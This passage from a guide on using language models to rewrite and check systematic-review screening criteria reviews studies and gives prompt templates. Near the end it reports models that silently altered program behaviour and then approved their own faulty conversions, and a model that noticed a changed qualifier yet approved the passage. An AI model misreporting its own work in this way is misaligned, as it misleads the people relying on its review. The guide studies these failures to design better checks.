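Li and colleagues have since found that presentation accounts for part of this. They trained a small model to rewrite retrieved passages so that they addressed the question directly, as generated passages do. Llama 3's average accuracy on four sets of questions rose from 40.6% with the raw passages to 45.6% with the rewritten ones. They also report that rewriting reduced the bias towards generated text. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports no strong preference for model-written text when a model judged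 how relevant documents were to a search, though it tested only one pair of models.

A claim's apparent source also affects how much a model relies on it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that 13 open-weight models favoured claims from governments and newspapers over claims from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026), models relied more on statements from a document than on statements from the user in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set.

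None of these studies tested screening rules, but a rewrite has most of the features of the text that models favored in them. It is complete, closely matches the task, and may repeat a wrong rule in a definition, an example and a list of exclusions. Keeping the original sentence in the prompt preserves a condition that the rewrite dropped, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the original where the two disagree. Stating which one takes priority would be safer, and removing the conflict would be safer still.

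### Rewriting a rewrite

Repeated rewriting adds new errors and makes old ones harder to trace, because each version becomes the source for the next. The thirty rewrites of expert skills described earlier are the closest evidence on how this affects criteria. Other studies show that the damage builds up at different speeds.

Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own paraphrases up to five times. For research findings, most of the change in certainty came in the first round. For radiology sentences, the change kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them more certain after one round and 40% after five. The radiology text contained about three times as many hedging words, so more of them remained to be removed after the first round.

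In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), small models translated texts into another language and back as many as 100 times. In one chain through Thai, a text about a lorry driver fined for losing his load was about a fined bus by the tenth round, and by the fiftieth the bus was receiving compensation. Stricter prompts and a lower temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's wording is, reduced the distortion. But Belem and colleagues found that the certainty expressed in a text changed more often at a temperature of zero. A low temperature makes a rewrite more repeatable but doesn't reliably make it faithful.

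Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) ran the largest test, reported in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They gave 19 models pairs of ordinary editing tasks in which the second should undo the first, such as splitting a set of accounts by category and then merging it again. The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored 94% to 97% for similarity to the original after two edits and 72% to 81% after twenty. The damage consisted of a few severe errors in a document that otherwise looked intact. Newer models may do better, but this kind of damage is relevant to criteria.

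The first pair of edits did more damage than later pairs did on average. If every pair had been as damaging as the first, Claude Opus 4.6 would have finished at about 55% instead of 73%. In the results for expert skills, the first rewrite also did much of the damage. Stopping after one round therefore avoids only part of the problem. Starting each revision from the original wording at least prevents one round's mistakes from becoming the next round's instructions.

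A good result after one or two rounds also doesn't reliably predict later results. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were at 91.5% and 91.1% after two edits, but at 48.3% and 64.1% after twenty.

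## How to ask for the rewrite

The models that damaged expert skills had an open invitation to find problems and improve the text. A model can answer such an invitation by changing almost anything. A narrower request prevents some errors and makes others easier to find. This drafting procedure has seven steps:

1. Sort what is missing into unclear wording, public facts and private conventions, and ask a person about the private conventions.
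2. Leave the original text alone and have the model write notes to go beneath it.
3. Deal with one condition per line.
4. Label each line with its origin.
5. Make the smallest change that fixes a known problem.
6. Accept "not specified" as an answer.
7. Record the old wording, the new wording and the reason.

Nobody has tested the whole procedure. Steps 1, 2 and 5 have some experimental support, and the evidence on step 3 is mixed. The only support for steps 4, 6 and 7 is that researchers have built versions of them into working systems, without testing them separately.

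### Ask about what only the team knows

A model can list the gaps, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for the tutoring codebook, but only the team can settle its private conventions. The experts' answers improved that codebook far more than the model's own revision did.

The argument for letting the model guess is that most guesses are reasonable and questions take time. The tutoring experts needed about two and a half minutes per question.

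In a study by Sarkar and colleagues, a model could make assumptions when rewriting chatbot prompts but had to state them. It worked from logged conversations in which a user had shown dissatisfaction, and rewrote the message that led to the unsatisfactory reply. It first decided whether the message needed no changes, some changes or heavy changes. It also rated how plausible each assumption was and how much the rewrite depended on it. A chatbot then answered the rewritten message, and GPT-4o compared that answer with the logged one.

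When GPT-4o both rewrote the messages and answered them, the new answer won 79.6% of comparisons with the old one and lost 19.1%. Rewriting may account for only part of this result, because the old answers came from whichever chatbot the user had been talking to, and GPT-4o never answered the original messages. The answering model clearly mattered, since the win rate with Llama 3 8B's rewrites was 36.5% when Llama 3 8B answered them and 58.9% when GPT-4o did.

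The results on assumptions are more relevant to criteria. The researchers found possible assumptions in 74 of the 100 conversations they checked by hand, and judged them very plausible in 65% of those cases. But plausibility was not clearly related to whether the new answer was better. One worse answer was based on the assumption that the user had Excel 2016, which is believable but could easily be wrong.

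Rewrites also worked better later in a conversation, when the model had more of the user's own words to work from. For GPT-4o-mini, the win rate was 68% in conversations of fewer than five turns and 81% in longer ones. Sarkar and colleagues therefore recommend that a model ask a follow-up question early in a conversation instead of guessing. A one-sentence screening rule gives a model about as little information as an opening message.

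A list of assumptions is useful because someone can read it and turn the risky guesses into questions. The study didn't compare rewrites made with and without such a list, so it doesn't show that listing assumptions improves the rewrite.

### Keep the original and add notes beneath it

If the program pastes the original criteria into every prompt and the model writes only the notes that follow, the model can't drop the publication date.

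In *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on prompts that a larger model gradually made harder, either by adding one requirement at a time or by rewriting the whole prompt. The average score on three tests of instruction following was 43.19 with adding and 42.88 with rewriting. This is weak support for adding requirements, because the difference is about the size of the variation between runs and the prompts were training material.

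Their stronger argument is that if the model only adds requirements, anything that satisfies the longer prompt also satisfies the original. This protects against dropped conditions but not against new ones. A new condition such as "aged 65 or over" excludes the same studies whether it appears in a note or in a rewrite.

*ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test. It describes a system for conducting systematic reviews. Once researchers have confirmed their criteria, a model writes 350 to 550 words of guidance covering the focus of the review, definitions, kinds of study to include or exclude, and rules for close calls. The model then checks its draft against a nine-point list. The guidance goes into the screening prompt just before the unchanged criteria, and the model is instructed not to add or drop eligibility requirements. The model also sees the titles and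 opening lines of up to 200 candidate papers, so this isn't pure self-augmentation.

Xue and colleagues tested the system on 5,614 papers about four infectious diseases. Experts had included 854 of these papers. They compared the system with a single prompt that contained the same criteria without the guidance. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for included and excluded papers. The counts of papers are approximate and were calculated from the published averages.

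| Screening model | Macro F1 | Relevant papers missed | Irrelevant papers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 → 0.766 | 77 → 97 | 1,210 → 780 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.632 → 0.776 | 42 → 109 | 1,690 → 715 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.567 → 0.757 | 22 → 77 | 2,170 → 870 |

The higher F1 scores come from rejecting irrelevant papers. All three models also missed more of the relevant ones, and GLM-5.3-Flash missed more than three times as many. People can discard an irrelevant paper when they read it in full, but they may never see a relevant one that the model has rejected. A review that aims to find every relevant study could therefore end up worse despite the higher F1 scores.

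The comparison can't show how much of either change came from the guidance. The full system also used its own screening procedure and a five-level rating, and each method ran only once per model. The researchers had refined the system using scores on these same papers, so the improvement may be smaller on a new review.

The extra text costs little. Screening a thousand papers with GPT-6 Luna cost 13 cents with the single prompt and 23 cents with the full system.

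Contradictions are a bigger concern, so the screening prompt should give the original priority over the notes. If the original is too muddled to keep, a person should correct it first and then freeze the corrected version.

### One condition per line

The rubric-writing systems in *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) and *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) require each criterion to test one thing and make sense by itself. Writing each condition on a separate line lets you check, change or remove it without touching the others. It doesn't necessarily make a hard judgement easier, as the experiments on splitting combined screening rules showed.

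Splitting can also change the meaning. Suppose a model divides "exercise programmes for older people" into "the study tests an exercise programme" and "the study includes older people". A study that trains students and uses older people only as a comparison group would meet both conditions. Rubricon's instructions address this by keeping two requirements together when neither is useful alone, such as a longitude and a latitude. The falls sentence has three conditions: the date, the exercise programme for older people and the reporting of falls.

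The model should list every condition in the original, including those that need no note. A missing condition is then easy to spot, because a phrase in the original has no matching line in the list.

### Label where each line comes from

Rubricon's prompts include what its designers call a provenance check. If a new criterion demands specific content, such as a number, name or date, that content must appear in the task, follow from it by ordinary reasoning or be common knowledge. Otherwise the model must drop the criterion or reword it so that a correct answer can still pass. The designers were concerned that a grader who checks only whether a figure is present will reward an invented one and penalise an answer that admits the figure is unknown.

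For criteria, the same idea gives four labels, and each calls for a different check.

| Origin | What the model must supply | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The exact words of the original | A program checks that the words are there |
| Follows from the text | The exact words and the reasoning | A person checks the reasoning |
| Domain fact | A claim specific enough to look up | Someone looks it up |
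| Assumption | The question that the line answers | The line stays out until the team replies |

People can use the labels to decide where to look, but the labels can be wrong. A model might label "aged 65 or over" a domain fact because many studies use that limit, when it is an assumption about this team. A matching quotation proves only that the words appear in the source, as Xue and colleagues warn about the excerpts their system collects.

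A related rule in ReviewPilot's checklist requires each kind of excluded study to trace back to an exclusion criterion "or to the focus and its setting". The model infers the setting from the aims of the review, so in the falls review it could decide that the setting is ordinary life at home and exclude care-home studies without breaking the rule. Accepting only confirmed criteria as grounds for exclusion would prevent this. It might also let in more irrelevant papers, since much of ReviewPilot's guidance describes studies that look relevant but lie outside the review's focus.

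Rubricon's measured gain is for the whole system. Tkachenko and colleagues ranked answers from eight models using the generated rubrics and expert ones, then measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relationship. Rubricon averaged 0.428 across four benchmarks, compared with 0.393 for the best competing method. Both methods used sample answers and, on two benchmarks, material written by experts, in addition to the task and the model's own knowledge.

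In the first round, the initial rubric scored 0.364. The score was 0.362 after a step in which the model quoted each requirement in the task and added any that the rubric lacked. The two steps that include the provenance check raised the score to 0.395, but in those steps the model mainly writes sample answers and looks for flaws that the rubric misses, so the check may have contributed nothing to the gain. The check is still useful because it makes unsupported criteria easier to find.

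### Fix a confirmed problem with the smallest change

Additions that look sensible can make criteria worse. One of Rubricon's test questions was whether lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, was available in a Nigerian village. Rubricon added ten criteria, and the rubric's agreement with one written by physicians fell from 0.632 to 0.531. One addition required a disclaimer that the advice didn't replace seeing a health professional. Only the answer that the physicians' rubric rated lower had such a disclaimer. After the system removed that criterion and three others, agreement rose to 0.682.

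RubricArmor changes a rubric only after finding an answer that exposes a fault in it. In each round:

1. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task.
2. A second model confirms that the answer passes the rubric.
3. A judge that can't see the rubric confirms that the flaw is real and serious.
4. Another model makes the "smallest task-grounded change" that would catch the flaw.
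5. The new rubric must then mark the flawed answer down, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria are still there.

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row with no accepted change.

Yang and colleagues used the rubrics to choose the better of two answers on nine test sets. The versions below show how much the confirmed failures mattered.

| How the model produced the rubric | Average accuracy |
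|---|---|
| Written once, with no repair | 70.11% |
| Repaired after a model described possible flaws | 71.69% |
| Repaired after a model wrote an ordinary answer that passed | 72.80% |
| Repaired after a confirmed failure | 77.09% |

Asking a model what might be wrong with its own rubric improved results by less than two points on average. On one test set it lowered accuracy from 74.67% to 69.08%, probably because some of the repairs penalised good answers. The full method improved on the original rubric on all nine sets. It also hardly lengthened the rubrics, raising the average on one benchmark from 4.36 criteria to 4.66. The instruction to make the smallest change was not tested separately, but it fits the earlier finding that the models that removed the least from expert skills did best with their rewrites.

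All of this worked without retrieval or human input, probably because the tasks already determined what counted as a good answer. The models could therefore work out what the rubric had missed. In one example, the rubric required only that the answer name Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia passed. On some tests, the method helped stronger rubric-writing models less. On a benchmark of hard answer pairs, it added 11.5 points with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 0.9 with GLM-5.1, whose first rubrics were much better.

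A screening team can borrow the method, but a person has to act as the judge. A model could invent an abstract that meets the written criteria but that the team may not want to include. For example, the abstract might describe a study in which older people train on a treadmill that trips them while researchers count their falls into a safety harness. The study would meet criteria that ask for an exercise programme for older people and a report of falls, but only the team can say whether including it would be a mistake.

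If nobody has found a problem yet, the team can run the original criteria on a few dozen papers and read the decisions. Waiting for a mistake before rewriting will let some errors into the first batch, but rewriting in advance could damage criteria that already worked.

### Let the model leave a gap open

Tkachenko and colleagues tell their reviewing model that it doesn't have to find gaps, and that an empty list is a correct answer when nothing important is missing. Sarkar and colleagues' prompt similarly lets the model reply that a message needs no changes.

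When rewriting criteria, the model also needs a way to report a gap without filling it. It can write "not specified", but a cautious model could write that for every line. The request should therefore ask for an example with each reported gap: an item that the criteria don't clearly accept or reject. If the model can't describe one, there is probably no gap.

The model applying the criteria needs instructions for any gaps that remain when screening starts. The safest choice is to pass the affected papers to a person. If 40 papers have participants aged 60 to 64, someone could screen them in about an hour at the 89 seconds per paper mentioned earlier. If hundreds of papers are affected, asking the team for an age limit is much faster.

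Abstracts also omit information. ReviewPilot's instructions allow a paper to be excluded only for what the study did, never for what its abstract omits, and the system keeps papers rated "uncertain" for a full reading. The team should approve a rule like this too, because it can greatly change how many papers people have to read.

### Keep a log

Each change needs a record of the old wording, the new wording, the reason and who approved it. RubricArmor's repair model has to explain the failure, what in the task justifies the change and how the new criteria catch the problem. An explanation may not describe how the model arrived at the change, but it gives the reviewer a specific claim to check.

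ReviewPilot also records decisions. To overrule the system on a paper, a researcher selects the rule that applies and gives a reason. The original decision stays in the history. When someone changes confirmed criteria, the system marks the results that depended on them as outdated until it runs again. A team using a spreadsheet can get most of this benefit by numbering each version of the criteria and storing that number with every decision.

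A log of the changes takes little effort to keep and lets a team undo one bad change without losing the good ones. Nobody has measured whether it improves the criteria.

### A template and its output

The following prompt combines the steps. Some models in the study by Sarkar and colleagues carried out the user's request instead of rewriting it, so the prompt includes an instruction not to apply the criteria.

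```
Below are the criteria for a screening task. They are final.
Do not rewrite them, and do not apply them to anything.
Draft notes that will appear beneath them.
```

CRITERIA: [original text]
KNOWN PROBLEM: [the mistake and the item it affected, or "none"]

1. List every condition in the criteria, one per line, in its
   exact words. Keep words together if splitting them would
   change the meaning.
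2. Add a note only where it fixes the known problem or prevents
   a likely misreading. Make it as short as possible.
3. Label each line: STATED, FOLLOWS FROM THE TEXT, DOMAIN FACT
   or ASSUMPTION.
4. Do not use an assumption as a note. Write NOT SPECIFIED,
   describe an item that could go either way, and ask the one
   question that would settle it.
5. Give a reason for each note.

If no notes are needed, say so. That is a good answer.
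```

For the falls review, a good reply would look like this:

| Words in the criteria | Note | Origin | Reason or question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "published since 2000" | None needed | Stated | |
| "exercise programmes for older people" | Tai chi and balance training are exercise. Other types also count. | Domain fact | An abstract may name the activity without calling it exercise. |
| "older people" | Not specified | Assumption needed | The participants are aged 60 to 64. Should the study be included? |
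| "report falls" | Falls must be among the study's results. | Follows from the text | Many abstracts mention falls only as background. |
| "report falls" | Not specified | Assumption needed | The abstract describes a trial of balance training but gives no results. Should it go to full reading? |

The reply has no line about randomised trials, care homes or how a study counts falls, because the original sentence already allows all of those studies. A model that added such a line would have to quote words from the original that support it, and there are none.

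Suppose the team answers that studies of people aged 60 to 64 are eligible and that unclear abstracts should go to full reading. The first answer may need a follow-up, since a study of people aged 55 to 80 could still go either way. Fall-prevention researchers have accepted both a minimum age and a mean age of 60, so the team should choose one. If it chooses the mean, the log entry would be:

| Old wording | New wording | Reason | Approved by |
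|---|---|---|---|
| "older people" | Note added: "The participants' mean age is 60 or over." | The original gave no age. | The review team |

The team's answers should go into the notes in its own words. Asking the model to polish them would start another rewrite.

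## Checking the wording against the original

A model may drop or add a condition even when the request is careful, so someone should compare the rewrite with the original before using it. The checks in this section need only the two texts, so a team can run them on the day it writes its criteria, before anyone has labelled a paper. The examples use the seven-clause rewrite of the falls sentence because it contains several errors.

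### Counting kept and added conditions

The simplest check is to split both texts into single conditions and match them. Each original condition needs a counterpart in the rewrite, and each clause of the rewrite needs a basis in the original. Two figures summarise the result:

recall = original conditions kept ÷ all original conditions

unsupported share = clauses of the rewrite with no basis in the original ÷ all clauses of the rewrite

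RubricBench's comparison of generated and human rubrics used much the same measures. For this count, "exercise programmes" and "older people" are separate conditions.

| Original condition | Matching clauses in the rewrite |
|---|---|
| Published since 2000 | None |
| Exercise programmes | 2 (exercise programme) and 3 (tai chi and balance training) |
| Older people | 1 (aged 65 or over) |
| Report falls | 4 (reports falls) and 5 (as a rate or a number of people who fell) |
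| No counterpart | 6 (randomised trial) and 7 (living at home) |

The rewrite keeps three of the four original conditions, so recall is 0.75. Two of its seven clauses have no basis in the original, so the unsupported share is 0.29.

Both figures make the rewrite look better than it is. "Aged 65 or over" counts as a match for "older people" because both are about age, although it narrows the rule. Clause 5 passes in the same way. These two clauses and clauses 6 and 7 all add new rules, so four of the seven clauses are new.

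It helps to mark each match as the same, narrower or wider. If only exact matches count, recall falls to 0.5 and the unsupported share rises to 0.57.

The figures also depend on how someone splits the text into conditions. With "exercise programmes for older people" as one condition, the first count gives a recall of two in three. Both figures also give every condition equal weight, however many papers it affects. For a single set of criteria, the list of unmatched and narrowed conditions is therefore more useful than either figure. The figures are more useful to a developer who has to decide which of hundreds of rewritten criteria a person should read first.

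### Whether each text follows from the other

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For criteria, this gives two questions:

1. Does every study that meets the rewrite also meet the original? If not, the rewrite lets in studies that the original kept out.
2. Does every study that meets the original also meet the rewrite? If not, the rewrite excludes studies that the original allowed.

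The falls rewrite fails both. It would accept a suitable trial from 1995, and it would reject a care-home study from 2015.

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, explain why checking implications in only one direction isn't enough. They check theorems that a model has translated into Lean, a proof-checking language. A translation that claims too much still implies everything the original theorem implies, so checking only its consequences can't reveal the error. Checking only what would be enough to prove the translation misses one that claims too little.

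One system writes test statements based on the original theorem and uses Lean to check how they relate to the translation. On a benchmark of 2,183 theorem pairs, it caught 89.6% of the translations whose meaning had changed, compared with 63.3% for a model acting as judge. It wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful translations.

To write good tests, the system first makes a faulty version of the theorem, for example by deleting an assumption. A model then looks for a statement that distinguishes the faulty version from the original. A screening team can do the same by deleting "published since 2000" from a copy of its criteria and asking for a study that the two versions would classify differently. If the rewrite gives the same result for that study as the faulty version, it has lost the date limit.

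If each such test exposes an error with probability α, k independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − α)^k, so a few tests are enough when α is reasonably high. Mohammad and Sheikh estimate α at about 0.31 for the hardest type of error to expose, so 13 tests would bring the chance of missing it below 1%. This calculation assumes the checker is always right. Ordinary criteria have no equivalent of Lean, so a model has to judge whether one statement follows from another, and it will make mistakes.

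A useful addition fails the second question by design. Suppose the team approves a minimum mean age of 60. Every study that meets the new criteria still meets the old ones, but a study with a mean age of 59 might meet only the old ones. The line about tai chi fails for a different reason. A checker that compares only the wording will find nothing in the original sentence that implies it.

A rule that requires a pass in both directions therefore suits rewording but will reject most enrichment. *BiCon-Gate* (2026) describes a system of this kind for fact-checking conversations. The system rewrites colloquial claims in plainer language, tests entailment and contradiction in both directions, and keeps the original claim if the rewrite isn't consistent with it.

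It makes more sense to require enriched criteria to pass the first question, unless the team has deliberately widened its rule. Each failure on the second question needs either a source for an added fact or the team's approval for a new rule. Notes beneath the unchanged original pass the first question unless they contradict the original.

### Questions about each text

Another check is to write questions about the criteria and have a model answer them twice, once given only the original text and once given only the rewrite.

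| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Can the review include a study from 1995? | No | Yes |
| Must the study report falls? | Yes | Yes |
| What is the minimum age? | Not specified | 65 |
| Must the study be a randomised trial? | No | Yes |
| Must the participants live at home? | No | Yes |

The first two questions come from the original and the other three from the rewrite. Both sets are necessary, because the original sentence alone wouldn't prompt a question about randomised trials. The model must also be allowed to answer "not specified", or it may answer 65 both times and hide the difference.

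Questions about a text's content can reveal changes in meaning that measures of similar wording miss. *When Less is More* (2026) tested models that compress a passage into a short numerical code, from which another model reconstructs the text. In one of its examples, "The dwarves are funny, except maybe Thorin" can come back as "Except for the dwarves, Thorin is funny". Nearly all the words are the same, but the exception now applies to the wrong characters.

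A text can score high on word overlap with its source and still lose meaning. At the mildest compression, the largest Qwen model scored 0.97 for word overlap and the smallest scored 0.95. On questions about details such as who did what and which words a qualifier applied to, the largest was right 69% of the time and the smallest 83%. Compressing text into a code is very different from rewriting criteria, so these results don't show how often rewrites go wrong.

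### Comparing typed fields

A stricter method sorts the details of each text into fixed fields, such as numbers, units, dates, conditions, exceptions and the strength of an obligation. A program then compares the two texts field by field. In the falls example, the minimum age field is empty in the original and contains 65 in the rewrite, so the comparison catches the narrowing that passed as a match earlier.

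Ahir (2026), in *IDRAAK*, designed such a record for technical requirements. In one example, "shall respond within 50 milliseconds" becomes "should respond within 50 microseconds", which changes both the obligation and the unit. To test several ways of finding such changes, Ahir generated 300 requirements from templates and made 890 altered versions of them. Of these versions, 142 were harmless paraphrases and 748 had a different meaning. Ahir tested only one model, GPT-4o-mini.

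| Method | F1 | Matthews correlation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules fill the fields and a program compares them | 0.898 | 0.474 | 0.1 seconds |
| Rules and the model fill the fields and a program compares them | 0.918 | 0.501 | 181 minutes |
| The model compares the texts, using one prompt with six examples | 0.983 | 0.888 | 17 minutes |
| The model compares the texts, with the rules' findings in its prompt | 0.926 | 0.411 | 27 minutes |

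The single prompt was clearly the best. Its six examples covered a harmless paraphrase, a changed number, a reversed meaning, a swapped name, a weaker obligation and an omission. The correlation is a better guide than F1 here, because a program that flagged every version as changed would have an F1 of 0.913, higher than that of the fixed rules.

The comparison with more elaborate designs is incomplete. Ahir also built a pipeline of eight specialised agents but reports its results only with fixed rules in place of the model. Those results matched the first row exactly. In the last row, usage limits forced about 200 of the 890 cases back onto the rules. The study shows that one prompt can work well, but not how well eight agents using a model would have done.

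Real criteria will also be harder to check than requirements made from templates, especially since the six examples resembled the changes in the test. On pairs of general sentences that share most of their words, the same prompt's correlation fell to 0.451. The fixed rules found almost nothing there because such sentences contain few numbers or obligations. A program can still compare dates, numbers and words like "must" in criteria with little computation, but it shouldn't be the only check, because the rules caught only 65% of omissions even on the technical requirements.

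Another of Ahir's tests included 350 pairs in which one sentence followed from the other, though not necessarily the reverse, and the prompt flagged 343 of them as changed. A checker that looks for any difference in meaning will flag almost every enriched criterion, even when the additions are legitimate, so someone has to sort the approved differences from the rest.

### What to ask the checking model

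Asking a model for a general verdict is risky. Kaliutau found that models approved passages in which "often" had become "always". Qwen wrongly approved 27 passages after the surrounding text was reworded, and in 13 of those cases its explanation contained both the original word and the new one. This suggests that it often detected the change but approved the passage anyway.

The checklist that prevented most of these approvals listed what to compare: facts, qualifications, negations, possibility and necessity, frequency, scope and causes. It also required the model to reject any added or dropped statement, even if the overall meaning seemed the same. It isn't clear how often the checklist leads models to reject faithful versions. The only faithful versions in the test were exact copies with a heading added, and one of the four models rejected 8 of the 77 copies when using the checklist. The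 checklist might lead to more rejections of the faithful paraphrases that a real pipeline produces.

The following prompt is meant to produce a list of differences instead of a verdict. Nobody has tested it as a whole, but each part addresses a problem described above.

```
Compare the two sets of criteria below. Do not judge which is
better, and do not correct either one.

1. For each condition in the ORIGINAL, quote the matching words
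   in the NEW version, or write MISSING.
2. For each condition in the NEW version, quote the matching
   words in the ORIGINAL, or write NO BASIS.
3. Mark each match SAME, NARROWER, WIDER or DIFFERENT. Check
   numbers, dates, units, exceptions, "must" and "may", and
   which words each phrase applies to.
4. For everything not marked SAME, describe an item that the two
   versions would treat differently. If there is none, say so.
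```

### Checking whether added facts are true

All of these checks compare the rewrite with the original, so they can't distinguish a true addition from a false one. For example, a rewrite might add that the Otago programme consists of strength and balance exercises, which is true, or that it is a form of tai chi, which is false. The falls sentence supports neither claim, so each would raise the unsupported share by the same amount.

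Measuring similarity to a good reference text doesn't solve this either. Feng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions*, studied definitions for biomedical ontologies, which are structured vocabularies that record how terms relate. In one of their examples, "sphenoid bone" has become "pterygoid bone". Almost every other word matches the expert version, so a similarity score may stay high even though the definition names the wrong bone.

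Their measurements show the same weakness on a larger scale. Qwen2.5-14B wrote definitions for 973 anatomical terms and then listed the relationships that each definition implied, such as being part of a certain structure. A program looked up these relationships and structures in the ontology, and 52.3% of the definitions failed. The model used the error messages to rewrite the failed definitions up to five times, which reduced the failure rate to 2.5%. Average similarity to the expert definitions was 0.644 both before and after the repairs.

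The lookup checks only that the terms exist, so a definition can pass it and still be wrong. Before the repairs, only 11% of the relationships that the model listed matched those recorded in the ontology. A check for logical contradictions can also miss wrong definitions, and it found only four contradictions among the 949 definitions that had passed the lookup.

The false line about the Otago programme would also pass this kind of lookup, since the programme and tai chi are both real. Someone has to check the whole claim against a reliable source, such as a published description of the programme. This is quick if the writing model has labelled the facts it added, and the matching step will show any it didn't label.

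### Whether the writing model can check itself

The easiest reviewer to use is the model that wrote the text. Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, tested this kind of self-review on computer code, where running the old and new versions shows whether their behaviour differs. They had 11 models convert 60 short programs from Python 2 to Python 3. Twenty were hard cases that can run in Python 3 without an error but give a different result. For example, dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3.

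The models silently changed the behaviour of the hard programs in 39.7% of attempts, compared with 7.0% for simple programs that needed no conversion. Treating 2 and 2.0 as the same result would lower the first figure to about 27%. Each model then judged its own conversions in a separate request, without being told who had written them. The models approved 83 of the 262 faulty conversions of hard programs, or 31.7%.

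The models varied widely around this average. Six approved none of their own faulty conversions, while the other five approved between 21% and 100%. A model that rejected every conversion would also approve no faulty ones, so a low rate is reassuring only if the model also accepts good conversions. The model with the worst record sometimes stated correctly that the two versions of Python divide whole numbers differently, but then concluded that the behaviour was the same.

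Most of these models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but the results show that a team can't assume its model is a good reviewer. It can test the model by planting a few errors in a faithful rewrite, such as a missing date or a changed "must", and counting how many the model finds. The team can also give the model the rewrite without the planted errors to check for false alarms.

### Letting the model correct its own work

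Letting the reviewing model make corrections is also risky. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 open-weight models to reconsider their answers without new information. Always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on reading questions, 10 of 28 on maths problems and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect.

Whether revision helps depends on how good the first answers were:

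change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ah

Here a is the share of answers that were right at first, r is the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and h is the share of right answers it makes wrong. Two of Zhang's results show the effect.

| | Llama 3.1 8B on maths | Llama 3.1 70B on reading |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first (a) | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers repaired (r) | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Right answers spoiled (h) | 19.1% | 5.4% |
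| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models repaired the same share of their wrong answers. The larger model spoiled a much smaller share of its right answers but still lost accuracy, because it had so many more of them to spoil. Criteria that a team has written carefully carry a similar risk. If 19 of 20 lines are right, the model must repair wrong lines at 19 times the rate it spoils right ones to break even. It is safer to have the model list possible problems without changing the text.

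Other evidence is more favourable. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found that a second look improved the combined results of five models on every test. The clearest gains were on logic puzzles in which a model can check its answer against each stated constraint. Revision removed about 66% of the errors on these puzzles on average and spoiled a right answer in at most 2.1% of cases. On harder general questions, it spoiled a right answer in up to 13.25% of cases. Checking that a rewrite still has a date limit is much like checking one constraint in a puzzle, but deciding whether a definition of "older people" is what the team meant is different because the answer isn't in either text.

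Outside information can make correction more reliable. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the Reflexion method lowered average accuracy on one set of factual questions from 80.8% to 69.5% when models had no tools, but raised it to 88.0% when they did. Another method raised it to 85.5% without tools, so the procedure matters too. Models that already reasoned at length gained little from extra correction.

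The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a finding by Tsui that models can correct an error in a user's text but miss the identical error in their own earlier output. Having a fresh session check the rewrite might therefore help, though some models still approved their own faults when Reddy and colleagues did this.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models became worse at recognising correct answers the longer those answers stayed in the correction loop. Its system instead has the model answer checking questions without seeing its earlier response, much like the question test above.

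### A second model

A different model may notice different errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the same model found 64 of them. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 and missed the other 65.

GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the 29 texts where Song could compare them, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference small enough to be chance. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4. The texts were in Korean and a program matched reviews to errors partly by Korean keywords, but most of Claude's reviews in this comparison were in English.

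The type of text and the strength of the reviewer both seemed to matter. Other models did better than Claude on the tutorials, which are the closest of the three text types to written criteria, but Claude did better on code. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest reviewer, scored no higher overall than a fresh session of Claude, so a cheap second model may add little.

In Kaliutau's results, Gemma was the weakest judge of the passages it had rewritten, even with the checklist. This also seems to support using a second model as the judge. But Gemma had also done worst on passages where it had reworded nothing, so its failures probably reflect weak checking in general more than bias towards its own text.

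### A person

People remain the usual standard for judging whether two texts mean the same, though they don't always agree. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic filters with human judgements of 4,452 paraphrases written by models. The filters had an F1 of 91 out of 100 on changes to a more formal style, but only 54 on switches between active and passive sentences, where people had rejected more than half of the paraphrases that the filters accepted. The annotators also disagreed with each other more on these switches. They were judging whether each paraphrase sounded natural and followed its instructions as well as whether it kept the meaning, so not every rejection was about meaning.

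The team can use a model to spot that "65 or over" is narrower than "older people", but only the team can decide whether to keep the narrower wording. So the person who checks the rewrite should know the project, or be able to ask someone who does, and should work from the original sentence to catch dropped conditions.

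## Testing whether the model follows the written criteria

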